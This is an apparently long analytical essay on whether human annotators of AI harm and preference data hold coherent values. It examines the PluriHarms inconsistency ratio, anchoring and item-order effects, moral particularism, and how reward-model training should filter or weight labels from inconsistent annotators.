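| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |
| Finding security flaws in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |

In the reactor pair, one version's average rating was 15 points higher than the other's. The higher-rated version asks for steps that ignore the alarms, while the other asks how to get the most power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Both requests are dangerous, but many annotators may have thought the higher-rated one showed more reckless intent, in which case the two versions aren't quite equivalent.

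The app pair is better evidence of unstable judgements. Its averages are almost equal, so the large gaps must have gone in both directions. Nobody rated the same wording twice, so the gaps could reflect constructed preferences, as the researchers propose, or ordinary noise. A follow-up survey with only 15 participants and two pairs of harm prompts found a significant difference between wordings for one pair.

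Neither analysis tests whether annotators hold a coherent position across different items. The PRISM cases repeat an item, and the equivalent pairs reword one. The four unequal pairs come closer because they use different items with an expected order, but each pair covers a separate topic. Two items are enough to detect a reversal, but not to show whether an annotator holds a position across a range of cases.

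### Comparing variation within and across topics

Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to a cross-item test with a measure they call the inconsistency ratio. They reason that someone with structured views should rate prompts on the same topic more similarly than prompts chosen at random.

They began by having three language models label each PluriHarms prompt with any of 36 harm themes, such as self-harm, privacy or financial stability, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they calculated the variance of the annotator's ratings. They then repeatedly drew random sets of the same size from all of that annotator's ratings and averaged the variances. The ratio for annotator $a$ on theme $t$ is

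$$\text{ratio}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within theme } t}{\text{average variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

For example, an annotator's ratings of seven privacy prompts might have a variance of 300. If random sets of seven of her ratings have an average variance of 1,000, her ratio for privacy is 0.3. Annotators who spread their answers over the whole scale aren't penalised, because each is compared with her own ratings.

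The researchers interpret a ratio well below 1 as a sign of stable or structured preferences, near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones, and well above 1 as a sign of pronounced instability.

Most annotators had an average ratio below 1. The regression baseline was 0.87, which suggests that typical ratios weren't far below 1. The averages formed a continuous spread, with no separate cluster of bad annotators.

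The most striking result was that less consistent annotators tended to be more lenient. An annotator's average ratio correlated with her average harm rating at −0.65, and the half of annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the other half did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes labels more permissive, and therefore argue against treating it as random error that a better statistical model could account for.

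### Variation within a topic can be coherent

The ratio ignores which rating goes with which prompt, so an annotator could shuffle her ratings among the prompts in a theme without changing it. Suppose Tom and Ruth give the same ratings everywhere except on the four risky requests, where each accepts two and rejects two. If accepting counts as 0 and rejecting as 100, their ratings have the same variance and so the same ratio. But only Tom's answers fit a single position, because he accepts the two mildest risks while Ruth accepts the second mildest and the most serious.

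A coherent annotator can also reasonably vary her ratings within a theme, because the themes group prompts by topic, not severity. One example set from Li and colleagues runs from a question about the legal steps for buying a gun to a request for help smuggling guns. The final dataset includes at most two prompts from any one set, but a theme can still mix mild and grave prompts from different sets. Someone who ignores how serious each request is, and gives every prompt about children a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 30, gets a ratio of zero on both themes, while someone who judges only by severity could get a ratio near 1.

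A simple model shows how much depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose an annotator's rating is a prompt's true harm plus random noise. Let $V$ be the variance of true harm across the whole dataset, $v$ its variance within the theme, and $e$ the variance of the noise. Then

$$\text{ratio} \approx \frac{v+e}{V+e}$$

In this invented example, $V$ is 1,000.

| Noise variance | Theme with a narrow range of harm ($v = 500$) | Theme as varied as the dataset ($v = 1{,}000$) | Theme with a wide range of harm ($v = 1{,}500$) |
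|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 250 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 |

In a theme less varied than the dataset, the ratio works as intended, and noisier annotators score higher. In a theme as varied as the dataset, a perfectly steady annotator and a very noisy one both score 1. In a theme more varied than the dataset, extra noise lowers the ratio, so the noisier annotator looks more consistent.

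The published results suggest that the mix of prompts matters a great deal. Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a model to 2,216 ratios from 97 annotators and split the variance into 0.036 for the theme, 0.008 for the annotator and 0.026 for everything else. The theme therefore accounts for about half of the variance and the annotator for about a ninth.

Averaging each person's ratios, about 23 of them, across themes makes the annotator's share of the variation more visible. If the leftover variation were independent from theme to theme, these components would give the averages a reliability of about 0.88. The true figure is probably lower, because one prompt can belong to several themes. So the averages probably do capture a real difference between people, but people may differ only in how they use the scale.

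The researchers also tried to predict the ratio from age, gender, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics. None was significant at the usual 5% level. They conclude that developers can't screen out inconsistent annotators in advance. That model didn't include average harm rating, which has by far the strongest reported link with the ratio.

### Strict annotators and the top of the scale

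An annotator's general strictness doesn't appear in the formula above, because shifting every rating by the same amount leaves the variance unchanged. This no longer holds when ratings reach the end of the scale.

Suppose a dataset has three mild prompts, with true harms of 0, 10 and 20, and three more serious prompts that share a theme, with true harms of 60, 80 and 100. Three annotators all rank the prompts correctly and make no random errors. One rates everything 20 points too low and another rates everything 20 points too high, except that ratings can't go below 0 or above 100.

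| Annotator | Mild prompts | Graver theme | Average rating | Ratio for the graver theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0, 0, 0 | 40, 60, 80 | 30 | 0.32 |
| Neutral | 0, 10, 20 | 60, 80, 100 | 45 | 0.24 |
| Strict | 20, 30, 40 | 80, 100, 100 | 62 | 0.10 |

The lenient annotator's ratio is three times the strict one's, though the two are equally consistent. The strict annotator wanted to give the last prompt 120, but the scale's maximum was lower, so her top two ratings were closer together than she intended. Across a group of such people, the ratio would fall as the average rating rose, as it does in the real data.

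The bottom of the scale has the opposite effect. If the three mild prompts formed a theme, the lenient annotator would get a ratio of 0 and the strict one 0.08. Which effect is larger depends on where the prompts fall on the scale. Some PluriHarms prompts are close to the top. The clearly harmful ones that Li and colleagues included as a check averaged 92, and one about gaining young children's trust online averaged 86. The ceiling could therefore account for some of the correlation of −0.65, but the published figures don't show how much.

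The ceiling would be a less likely explanation if lenient annotators still had higher ratios on prompts with average ratings in the middle of the scale. Having annotators rate the same prompts twice would be a more direct test, because truly inconsistent annotators should change their ratings more, but PluriHarms has no retest.

### How much would the labels change?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent annotators shifts average ratings by more than 13 points and reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures appear to overstate the effect.

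The low-ratio half and the high-ratio half differ by 13.2 points. If a developer dropped the high-ratio half, the average would rise by only about 6.6 points, because the average for the full set is midway between the two halves.

The 18.6% seems to be the sum of two separate comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above the midpoint. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the low-ratio half changed the verdict on 17 of the dataset's 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the high-ratio half changed it on 11 (7.3%). Together these make 18.7%, which is closer to the reported figure than anything else in the published results. If the figure was calculated this way, removing the high-ratio annotators changes about one verdict in nine, rather than almost one in five.

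Even 11.3% may be high for an ordinary dataset, since PluriHarms has a deliberately high share of borderline prompts. A small change in the pool of annotators can change the verdict on these prompts. If 45% of annotators consider a prompt harmful, the majority of a five-person panel will call it harmful 41% of the time. If the share rises to 55%, that figure rises to 59%. Any split that separates strict from lenient annotators would therefore change some verdicts, even if the lenient ones were consistent.

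### Predicting an annotator's other ratings

Li and colleagues collected better evidence that annotators' judgements carry over from one item to another, although they were studying how well AI systems can adapt to individuals. They used 100 of the 150 prompts for learning about an annotator, then asked language models to predict the annotator's ratings on the other 50.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Average error (points out of 100) |
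|---|---|
| no ratings | 26.3 |
| average ratings of 100 prompts | 25.4 |
| a written summary of the annotator's values, based on her ratings | 23.3 |
| the annotator's own ratings of 100 prompts | 19.6 |

An annotator's own ratings clearly improved predictions, so her answers to some prompts contain information about her answers to others. Much of that information could be general leniency, since a model can predict high ratings from her earlier high ratings without any information about her values. None of the methods tested simply moved the average ratings up or down for each person, which would have shown how much of the improvement leniency explains. Leniency might also help explain why the written summaries did worse than the ratings, because a list of someone's values may leave out how she uses a scale. Li and colleagues suggest that the summaries miss some of the factors behind people's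 judgements.

A further result suggests that annotators differ in more than leniency. When the model received only 10 or 20 of an annotator's ratings, it predicted that annotator's rating of a new prompt better if the ratings were for similar prompts than if they were for random ones. If only leniency carried over, random prompts should have worked about as well. The choice of examples made no consistent difference when the model received average ratings instead, so the benefit seems to come from something specific to the annotator. This fits the idea that people hold views on particular topics that apply across several prompts. It doesn't show that those views follow from a single position on a value, since similar prompts may share little besides their subject.

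Li and colleagues also used questionnaires about the annotators' morals and values to check whether general values predicted harm ratings. One factor from the questionnaires contrasted power and authority with benevolence and concern for everyone. Annotators nearer the authority end reacted more strongly to sexual content and less strongly to child harm, but the effects were tiny. For each standard deviation towards authority, the effect of sexual content on ratings grew by 0.036 standard deviations. A narrower measure might predict ratings better, because the questionnaires covered much broader values than a cross-item test would and the researchers describe the factors as only weakly interpretable.

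### Other recent studies

Other work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly asked annotators to judge the same items again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people rejudged pairs of replies after three days and preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the uncertainty is even greater because all the comparisons came from the same ten people.

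The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* judged how similar two responses were, a task that depends little on values. When they rated a pair again, they gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. They were evidently paying attention, since they gave identical responses the top score in 46 of 48 checks. So even careful annotators with a fairly concrete task changed a third of their overall ratings and a quarter of their form ratings by at least a point.

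*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looked for consistency across different items. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and explained their choices. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.31 to 0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each had recognisable habits. One chose "neutral" most often, and another chose "contradiction" most often. Such habits can make a person's labels predictable across items without involving any value. In PluriHarms they would be hard to separate from a real position, because annotators rate harm in the same direction on every item. The Berkeley hate speech project wrote its questions to fit one scale, but its annotators judged social media comments.

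## Does a coherent pattern show that the annotator already held the value?

Suppose a project runs the full test of autonomy, and Tom's eight answers fit one dividing line while Ruth's don't. These results don't show that Tom held a position on autonomy before anyone asked him, or that Ruth held none. Tom could have given orderly answers without any prior position, and Ruth could have a considered view that no dividing line describes.

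### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two wines. For each product, the students first said whether they would buy it for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so the students had a reason to answer honestly.

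The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. More than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. The students knew which products they preferred, but an irrelevant number affected how much they would pay. Across the six products, the correlation between the number and the offer ranged from 0.32 to 0.52, so the number accounted for roughly 10% to 27% of the variation in offers. The rest could have been real differences between students or noise.

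Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. If the first price falls inside the range, almost anything can influence their first decision, but they then make later decisions consistent with that one.

An annotator could do the same with risk. Grace is sure that the assistant should help the tired student and turn the patient away, but she could go either way on the water fast and the winter climb. If the fast comes first and she happens to decline, she will want to decline the riskier climb too, and she ends up helping only the student. If the climb comes first and she happens to help, she will want to help with the milder fast too, and she ends up helping three users. Either way, her answers fit a single dividing line perfectly.

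The effect of a first decision can last. In another of the experiments, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds and named the lowest payment they would take to hear each one again. Before each answer, the researchers asked whether a particular sum would be enough. Half the students were asked about 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other half about 90, 50 and then 10. For the first sound, the group that started at 10 cents wanted 34 cents on average, and the group that started at 90 wanted 73. By the third sound, both groups had considered the same three sums, and the group that started low had just been asked about 90 cents, but it still wanted less than the other group, 45 cents against 63.

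Retesting Grace may not reveal that her position grew out of an arbitrary first decision, because she may remember that decision and stick to it. The tester can check for this by choosing each annotator's first item at random. If annotators who start with a mild request end up, on average, with different positions from those who start with a serious one, the first item has shaped the positions. This test can show an effect across the group but not in Grace alone, since nobody can see how she would have answered had she started with the other item.

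### Answers that follow earlier answers

In *Self-Generated Validity and Other Effects of Measurement*, Feldman and Lynch (1988) argued that asking people about a belief can create it. Someone with no ready opinion may work one out from the answers she has just given, so her later answers will agree with her earlier ones.

In the same year, the psychologist Eric Knowles found that people's answers become more consistent as a questionnaire goes on. *Examining the Role of Item Sequencing of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire‐15* (Sparks, Cary and colleagues, 2026) describes his method. He rearranged a questionnaire to put each item in every possible position, so the later items weren't better questions overall than the earlier ones. The later an item came, the more closely the answers to it matched people's total scores.

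Knowles thought that people remember more about a topic as they answer questions on it, which makes their later answers more accurate. If so, the questionnaire brings out views that people already held. Gehlbach and Barge (2012), in *Anchoring and Adjusting in Questionnaire Responses*, tested another explanation, that a respondent may start from her previous answer and move along the scale only until she reaches an option that seems good enough.

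In their first experiment, 172 teachers and trainee teachers rated their own multicultural competence on 50 items. One version of the questionnaire put 20 pairs of similar items side by side, and the other separated them. Across three experiments, answers to neighbouring items correlated more strongly, and better recall didn't consistently account for this. If recall were the whole explanation, answers to neighbouring items within a block on one topic should correlate no more strongly than answers to items further apart in the block. The researchers warn that the effect can raise a scale's apparent reliability without making it more accurate.

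Annotators with no position on autonomy could still seem coherent if each of their answers partly follows the one before. Suppose neighbouring answers correlate at 0.50. Answers two places apart then correlate at 0.25, answers three places apart at about 0.13, and so on. Over eight items the mean correlation is 0.21, which gives a nearly acceptable Cronbach's alpha of 0.69.

Shuffling the items for each annotator doesn't remove the carry-over. It spreads it evenly over all the pairs, and alpha stays about the same. But if the tester records the order, she can check whether the correlation falls as items get further apart. Answers that come from a single underlying position should correlate about equally however far apart the items are. She can also put unrelated items between the autonomy items, or spread the autonomy items over several days, so that annotators have no recent answer to copy.

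The evidence for these effects is mixed. *Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation* reports two studies, with 742 and 205 people, in which items appeared in random order and those placed closer together didn't correlate more. *The Item Context Effect* reports four experiments with 4,895 people in which earlier items had little effect on answers to personality questions or on how those answers correlated. Sparks and colleagues gave 600 people a questionnaire on loneliness and feeling like a burden, in a standard, reversed or random order. Across all three orders, alpha was 0.91 to 0.92 for one scale and 0.95 to 0.98 for the other.

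All of these null results come from questions about the respondents themselves. *The Item Context Effect* contrasts such questions with attitude questions, where researchers have found striking effects of earlier items. Gehlbach and Barge expect people to rely on a previous answer when two items look alike and they are unsure what they think. A series of unfamiliar requests to a chatbot, all rated on one scale, meets both conditions. Annotators are therefore probably more prone to the effect than people describing their own personalities, though none of these experiments involved annotators.

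### Liking the user or misreading the question

An annotator who agrees with every statement looks coherent until the tester reverses some of the items. Reversed items also reveal the halo effect, in which a general impression affects all of someone's ratings. For example, an annotator who finds the chatbot charming may rate its refusals as highly as its help.

An annotator's ratings can also form a coherent pattern because of her impression of the user. Suppose one calm, articulate man makes all eight requests and the annotator likes him. She rates help highly and refusals poorly, as someone who respects autonomy would. Contrast items, in which he puts other people at risk, would raise suspicion because she would favour him there too. A more direct check is to vary the user while keeping the requests the same, so that some annotators see the calm man ask about the climb and others see a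 rude man ask about it. If the ratings depend more on who is asking than on what he asks for, the annotators were mostly judging the user.

A consistent misreading is harder to find. Ghafouri and colleagues think personalised models may be appropriate when annotators hold different values, but not when annotators have only read the question differently.

Felix, for example, reads "acceptable reply" as "reply that the company could defend in court". His answers fit a single dividing line because more serious risks usually lead to more serious lawsuits. Tests for differential item functioning might reveal this reading if his whole profession shared it, and an interview could reveal it even if only Felix held it. The tester could also write items on which the two readings call for different answers. For example, the patient could make her request to an assistant that runs on her own computer,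 with no company to sue. If Felix now favors helping her, he was thinking about liability and not about her right to choose.

### Opinions learned as a package

People can also learn which answers belong together without accepting any principle that connects them. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) analyzed several decades of surveys from the United States and Britain and found that people hold stable policy views mainly when they know which positions go together ideologically and agree with their own party's positions. This suggests that much of the order in political opinions depends on knowing which positions go together.

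Annotators can learn a coherent set of positions from their guidelines. If the guidelines include worked examples about dangerous sports and medicines, an annotator with a good memory can give perfectly ordered answers on those subjects and repeat them on a retest. To find out whether the guidelines produced the order, the tester can give the items to some annotators before they read the guidelines and to others afterwards.

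A learned opinion can still be sincere, since people learn most of their values from somebody. The tester can check whether an annotator holds the opinion by asking her to apply it to a case the package never covered. Suppose a user wants to keep a venomous snake in his flat, where nobody else lives or visits. An annotator who has accepted the principle can compare the danger with risks she has already judged, while the answer of one who has only memorised the examples should be close to a guess. The tester would need a dozen or so such cases, because a guess between two replies is right half the time.

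### Can a thoughtful person fail the test?

Ruth would help the person fasting and the patient but turn away the student and the climber. She might be confused, or she might be judging each request on its merits.

Zaller and Feldman (1992) argue that most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues and answer survey questions by averaging over whichever ones come to mind. An ambivalent person's answers can therefore change even if she has thought about the subject more than most people have.

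Suppose an annotator has ten considerations about the winter climb, six for helping and four against. Each time she is asked, three of them come to mind at random, and she goes with the majority. She will choose to help two times in three, and her answers on two occasions will match 56% of the time, compared with 50% for someone tossing a coin. With one retest, a tester could hardly tell her from a person with no opinion, but her lean towards helping would emerge if the tester asked often enough, in varied ways.

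Ambivalence is a good defence for annotators whose answers change when they are asked again. It is a weaker defence for Ruth, because she gave the same four answers a week later. It could still apply to her if each request reliably brings the same considerations to mind, for instance if the patient always makes her think of consent and the climber of the rescue team.

Moral particularism offers a defence that suits Ruth better. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that moral judgement doesn't depend on having a suitable supply of principles. A fact that is a reason in one case, he argues, may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite. In one of his examples, borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her. But if she turns out to have stolen it from a library, he thinks the borrowing is no reason at all to return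 it to her, rather than a reason that is outweighed.

Ruth could say something similar about autonomy. She might explain that a user's choice usually counts in favour of helping, but that the student with a deadline and the climber with her heart set on a summit aren't really choosing, because of the state they're in. The person fasting and the patient have made calm decisions about their own bodies. Ruth would then have a reason for treating the cases differently, since she thinks there is little autonomy to respect in the first two. A scale that orders the requests only by how dangerous they are wouldn't capture this reason.

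An obvious reply is that Ruth has just stated a rule, that a user's choice stops counting when a pressing goal drives it. The tester can write ten new requests, five with such a goal and five without, and record what the rule predicts before Ruth sees them. Someone choosing at random would match at least nine of the ten predictions only about 1% of the time. The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made the general version of this argument in 2000. They argued that people learn to use words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, which would be impossible unless the cases had some pattern in common.

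Dancy accepts that a competent person can judge new cases, but he denies that she needs a rule she could write down in advance. A dying woman who wants to make one last dangerous journey has the most pressing deadline of anyone, yet many people would think the deadline makes her choice count for more. The tester can add an exception for the dying, but another case may then require an exception to that exception, and Dancy sees no reason why the list of exceptions must end. On his view, Ruth could fail a test based on her own stated rule and still have good judgement, because the rule was only her rough attempt to describe that judgement.

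This answer seems partly right, because failing one rule, or even several, doesn't prove that Ruth has no view. But someone who guesses could offer the same defence, so it isn't evidence that she has one. The tester needs a check that doesn't depend on a general rule. She can ask Ruth what decided a case, change that feature while keeping the rest, and see whether the answer changes. If the student's deadline was the problem, Ruth should help a student who has no deadline and simply prefers short nights. Another feature may occasionally decide the answer instead, so the tester should try this on many cases. She could also ask a colleague who has discussed dozens of cases with Ruth to predict her answers to new ones. A particularist can accept both checks, because a person who responds to the reasons in each case should respond when those reasons change.

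### Predicting later choices

Most of these checks depend on the tester having thought of the right alternative explanation. Checking whether annotators' positions predict a later choice in a different setting can rule out several alternatives at once. For example, a month after the test, the project could let annotators pick one of two assistants for their own use, one that usually helps with a warning and one that usually declines. Annotators would have no previous answer to copy and no rating scale to use generously. If their positions on autonomy predict their picks, those positions reflect something that lasts beyond the questionnaire.

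Some of the price experiments ended with a separate judgement of this kind. In one, 90 students named prices for listening to an unpleasant sound after considering a sum based on their social security number. The sum affected their prices, but not where they ranked the sound in a list of annoyances such as missing a bus. Later, the 44 students who heard three sounds chose between 30 seconds of one sound and 30 seconds with a finger in a tightened vise. Of those who had started with the low sum, 72% chose the sound, compared with 64% of the others.

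That difference wasn't significant, but with 22 students in each group, a true gap of 30 points would also be compatible with the result. An arbitrary first question can also affect choices that don't involve money. In another experiment, Ariely and colleagues asked some students whether they would rather hear the sound for one minute or drink a mixture of vinegar and a sports drink, and asked others the same question about three minutes. The one-minute group was later willing to put up with an average of 82 seconds of sound to avoid the drink, and the three-minute group with 162. These later choices had the same form as the first question, so the tester should make the later choice as different from the test as she can while keeping the same value at stake.

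A successful prediction doesn't rule out every other explanation. If the company runs both assistants, Felix would probably pick the one that declines, for the same reason as before. A learned package can also affect later choices, so the tester should include cases outside it. An annotator who holds the value might still pick an assistant for its speed, so a failed prediction doesn't prove that she lacks it, and several small choices are better evidence than one.

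Even a successful prediction shows only that the annotator has the value now. Glasman and Albarracín, in *Forming Attitudes That Predict Future Behavior*, combined results from 128 experimental conditions with 4,598 people. Attitudes predicted later behaviour better when they were stable and easy to recall, and reporting them often made them easier to recall. A long test of autonomy makes people report their attitude repeatedly, so it could turn a vague inclination into a real position, which would then predict what they do next month.

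To find out whether annotators held the value before the test, the tester can reverse the order for half of them, who would pick an assistant first and take the test a month later. If positions and picks correlate at 0.40 among those who took the test first but at 0.15 among those who picked first, taking the test probably created much of the correlation. The tester would need about 215 annotators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. If the two correlations are similar, and well above zero, the annotators probably held the value already, although the pick might itself have influenced the later answers. Labels that the annotators produced in ordinary work, before anyone mentioned autonomy, would avoid that problem.

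The same records could support Ruth. If she had been turning away users with deadlines and helping calm ones for months before the test, she already held a view, and the tester used the wrong scale to measure it. If Ruth, her colleagues and a statistical model can't predict either her earlier labels or her later choices, she may still be judging each case on its merits, but the tester has no evidence that she is.

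## What should be done with labels from annotators who look incoherent?

Suppose Ruth has already given a developer 2,000 labels when the tester finds that her answers fit no single position on autonomy. The developer must then decide whether to train on them. Dropping the labels is the right remedy for only some causes of incoherence.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

If the cause is noise, collecting more ratings helps. Asking the same annotator again gives a better estimate of what she thinks, but a developer who only wants the average rating of a reply should ask new people instead. In the erratic group described earlier, where noise made up 65% of the variance, asking 50 people twice would give an average with 35% more variance than asking 100 people once.

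Dropping noisy labels wastes information. The researchers behind *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded every "slightly better" choice because annotators repeated only 59% of them, compared with 74% of "much better" choices. This helped cut 673 preferences to 291. But suppose every annotator had a fixed preference and sometimes slipped. The repeat rates would then mean that 71% of the "slightly better" choices and 85% of the "much better" ones were right, and by a standard approximation a "slightly better" label would carry about a third as much information as a "much better" one. That is worth keeping at a lower weight. (The researchers retested only 29 "slightly better" choices, so the true repeat rate could also be no better than chance.)

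When an annotator has settled views about single items, as Ruth does, the developer should keep the labels and use a different model. Her answers are good evidence of what she thinks about sleep, fasting, mountains and medicine, but the developer shouldn't use them to estimate a general weight on autonomy. The developer should also collect labels on more kinds of request, because her views on one kind may be weak evidence of her views on another.

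If the tester has mixed two values, the developer can score them separately, often without collecting new labels. Coyne also recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions, though his reason is that questions of style, fact and politics call for different annotators and different ways of combining their answers. He points out that even "helpfulness" covers correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

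When annotators read a criterion differently, someone has to rewrite it. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using rubrics with concrete examples and replacing "high quality" with narrower terms such as "accurate", "complete" and "clearly written". The old labels may still be usable as answers to the question the annotators thought they were answering. For example, Felix's labels could help train a model of legal risk.

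The case for dropping labels is strongest for non-attitudes, where the annotator has no opinion to recover. For future labels, Ghafouri and colleagues propose adding an "unsure" or "cannot judge" option, not penalising people who use it, and treating heavy use as a sign that the item is ambiguous. This option differs from a tie, which means that two replies are about equally good. Some annotators who do have a view might also choose it to avoid the effort of forming an answer. To check for this, a developer could offer the option to a random half of annotators and see whether the extra answers from the other half repeat on a retest.

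### One score for each annotator

The reliability score that Ghafouri and colleagues build from the four consistency tests offers a more automatic approach. A developer multiplies each annotator's contribution to the training loss by her score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \text{Reliability}_a \cdot \mathcal{L}_a$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_a$ measures how badly the reward model predicts annotator $a$'s labels. A score of 0.5 halves the influence of everything she labelled.

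They offer three ways to combine the four tests, and Ruth's result depends on which one is used. Suppose a working cross-item measure replaces their formula, and she scores 0 on it and 1 on the other three tests. An equally weighted average gives her 0.75. Taking the lowest score gives her 0, so her labels get no weight. The third option checks stability over time and then stability across wordings, and she passes both.

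A single score also doesn't show why an annotator looks incoherent. Ruth has the same average as an annotator who scores 0.75 on every test, but her answers are perfectly steady and his are somewhat erratic, so asking again would help only with him. The score also lowers the weight of her labels on spelling and factual accuracy, although the evidence against her concerns only autonomy. A separate weight for each value would avoid that.

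Weights can also apply to single labels or items. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to items whose ratings change with the wording, or treating the reward model's predictions on those items as more uncertain. Filtering, the bluntest option, removes unreliable annotators or items before training. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that it can discard valid labels along with the noise, and they advise reviewing flagged cases by hand first.

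### What the checks cost

Ghafouri and colleagues describe three tiers of checking.

| Tier | What it adds | Stated extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | repeats of 5–8% of each annotator's items | 5–10% |
| 2 | reworded versions of 10–15% of items; cross-item analysis | 15–25% |
| 3 | a retest of 20–30% of items after one to two weeks; both wordings for each annotator; comparisons between populations; 10–20 interviews | 50% or more |

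Their worked example has five annotators who each give 2,000 labels at $0.50 apiece, which costs $5,000. Tier 1 adds 500 repeats, which cost $250. Tier 2 adds up to 200 more judgements so that some annotators see both wordings, which brings the extra labels to at most 7% of the original 10,000. They give the overall figure as 7–10%, well below the 15–25% in the tier's heading.

Even the lower figure allows only two to four hours for writing 1,000 reworded items, or 7 to 14 seconds each, and nothing for cross-item analysis. That analysis adds nothing to the total only if the ordinary items happen to include a good set on one value.

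Adding a purpose-written set adds relatively little work when each annotator already labels many items. The table compares their project with one that spreads 10,000 labels over 500 people. The set has 26 items, roughly the number a tester would need in the earlier example to judge individuals with a 5% error rate.

| Value items for each annotator | 5 annotators, 2,000 labels each | 500 annotators, 20 labels each |
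|---|---|---|
| 8 items, asked once | $20 (0.4%) | $2,000 (40%) |
| 8 items, asked twice | $40 (0.8%) | $4,000 (80%) |
| 26 items, asked twice | $130 (2.6%) | $13,000 (260%) |

For the small team, developing the items would cost far more than using them. A trial of eight items on 300 people would cost $1,200, not counting interviews or the writer's time. For the large crowd, testing everyone isn't feasible, but giving eight items twice to a random 100 people would cost $800. The results could show how much of the variation comes from annotators' positions, their views on specific items, and noise, but they couldn't justify removing any particular annotator.

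### Would a better noise model be enough?

A developer might object that statistical tools for handling inconsistent labels already exist. A reward model can include a reliability parameter for each annotator and an effect for each item, and in principle such models could fit any pattern of inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that some inconsistent labels are usable. Someone who picks reply A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and training on that preference can be reasonable. But they argue that standard noise models are poorly suited to inconsistency that leans in one direction, as it did in the harm ratings. They also object that these models treat non-attitudes and constructed preferences alike.

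The argument about direction is fairly weak, because a model can give each annotator a severity score, as the Berkeley hate speech project did, and can account for noisier annotators being more lenient. The complaint about lumping responses together is stronger, though mainly because most datasets lack the repeated items that any model would need to tell those responses apart.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, show how little a single label reveals. Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. It gives every comparison its own reliability weight, from 1 (trusted) through 0.5 (uninformative) to 0 (reversed). If a label is as likely to be reversed as not, and the true gap between the two replies' scores is $d$, the lowest possible error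 rate in telling which is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

This is 27% for a gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2, even if the developer knows the gap exactly. It approaches 50% as the gap approaches zero.

The method leaves most labels alone but can reverse those that conflict strongly with the model's predictions. If most annotators would turn the patient away, the method might treat Ruth's choice to help as a mistake and train the model on the opposite label. Reversing a label makes sense when the annotator slipped, but Ruth meant her answer, so reversing it would replace her opinion with someone else's.

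### Does filtering or weighting improve the model?

Ghafouri and colleagues call the effect on reward models "an open empirical question". No one seems to have published an experiment yet that filters or weights annotators by cross-item consistency and measures the result, but some work from 2026 tests related methods.

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a hidden true preference. They alternate between estimating this preference from the annotators' votes and estimating how often each annotator matches it. Training then gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 split gets 0.51.

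They applied this to two language models, three training methods and two datasets, and measured performance in three ways. Of the 36 results, 32 improved, 15 of them by a statistically significant amount. For example, one DPO-trained model's win rate on a set of difficult requests rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. Ten of the 15 significant improvements came from one training method, which on one dataset had left both models worse than before any training.

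Most of the benefit seems to come from correcting and removing labels rather than from the weights. In one set of DPO runs, using only the weights lowered the same win rate from 43.7% to 42.5%, while using only the new estimates of the true preference raised it to 45.4%. Those estimates also raised the share of comparisons counted as ties from 12% to 29%, and the researchers leave ties out of training.

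Luo and colleagues report that their model's win rate didn't fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels.

These results suggest that handling unreliable labels can improve a model's replies, but neither experiment measured whether annotators were consistent with themselves. Huang and colleagues judge an annotator's reliability by agreement with other annotators. One of their datasets doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each position in the list of votes as one person. They also used only helpfulness ratings, and people may disagree less about helpfulness than about autonomy.

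### Who gets removed?

A higher win rate after filtering wouldn't show that the data still represent the same people. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three ways of finding spammers on fairly subjective tasks. Most spammers' labels looked much like those of good annotators, and the filters sometimes removed honest people with minority opinions. With most of the methods, removing more people narrowed the range of opinion without catching spammers more accurately. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) argues that cleaning data after annotation often acts as "a secondary site of erasure".

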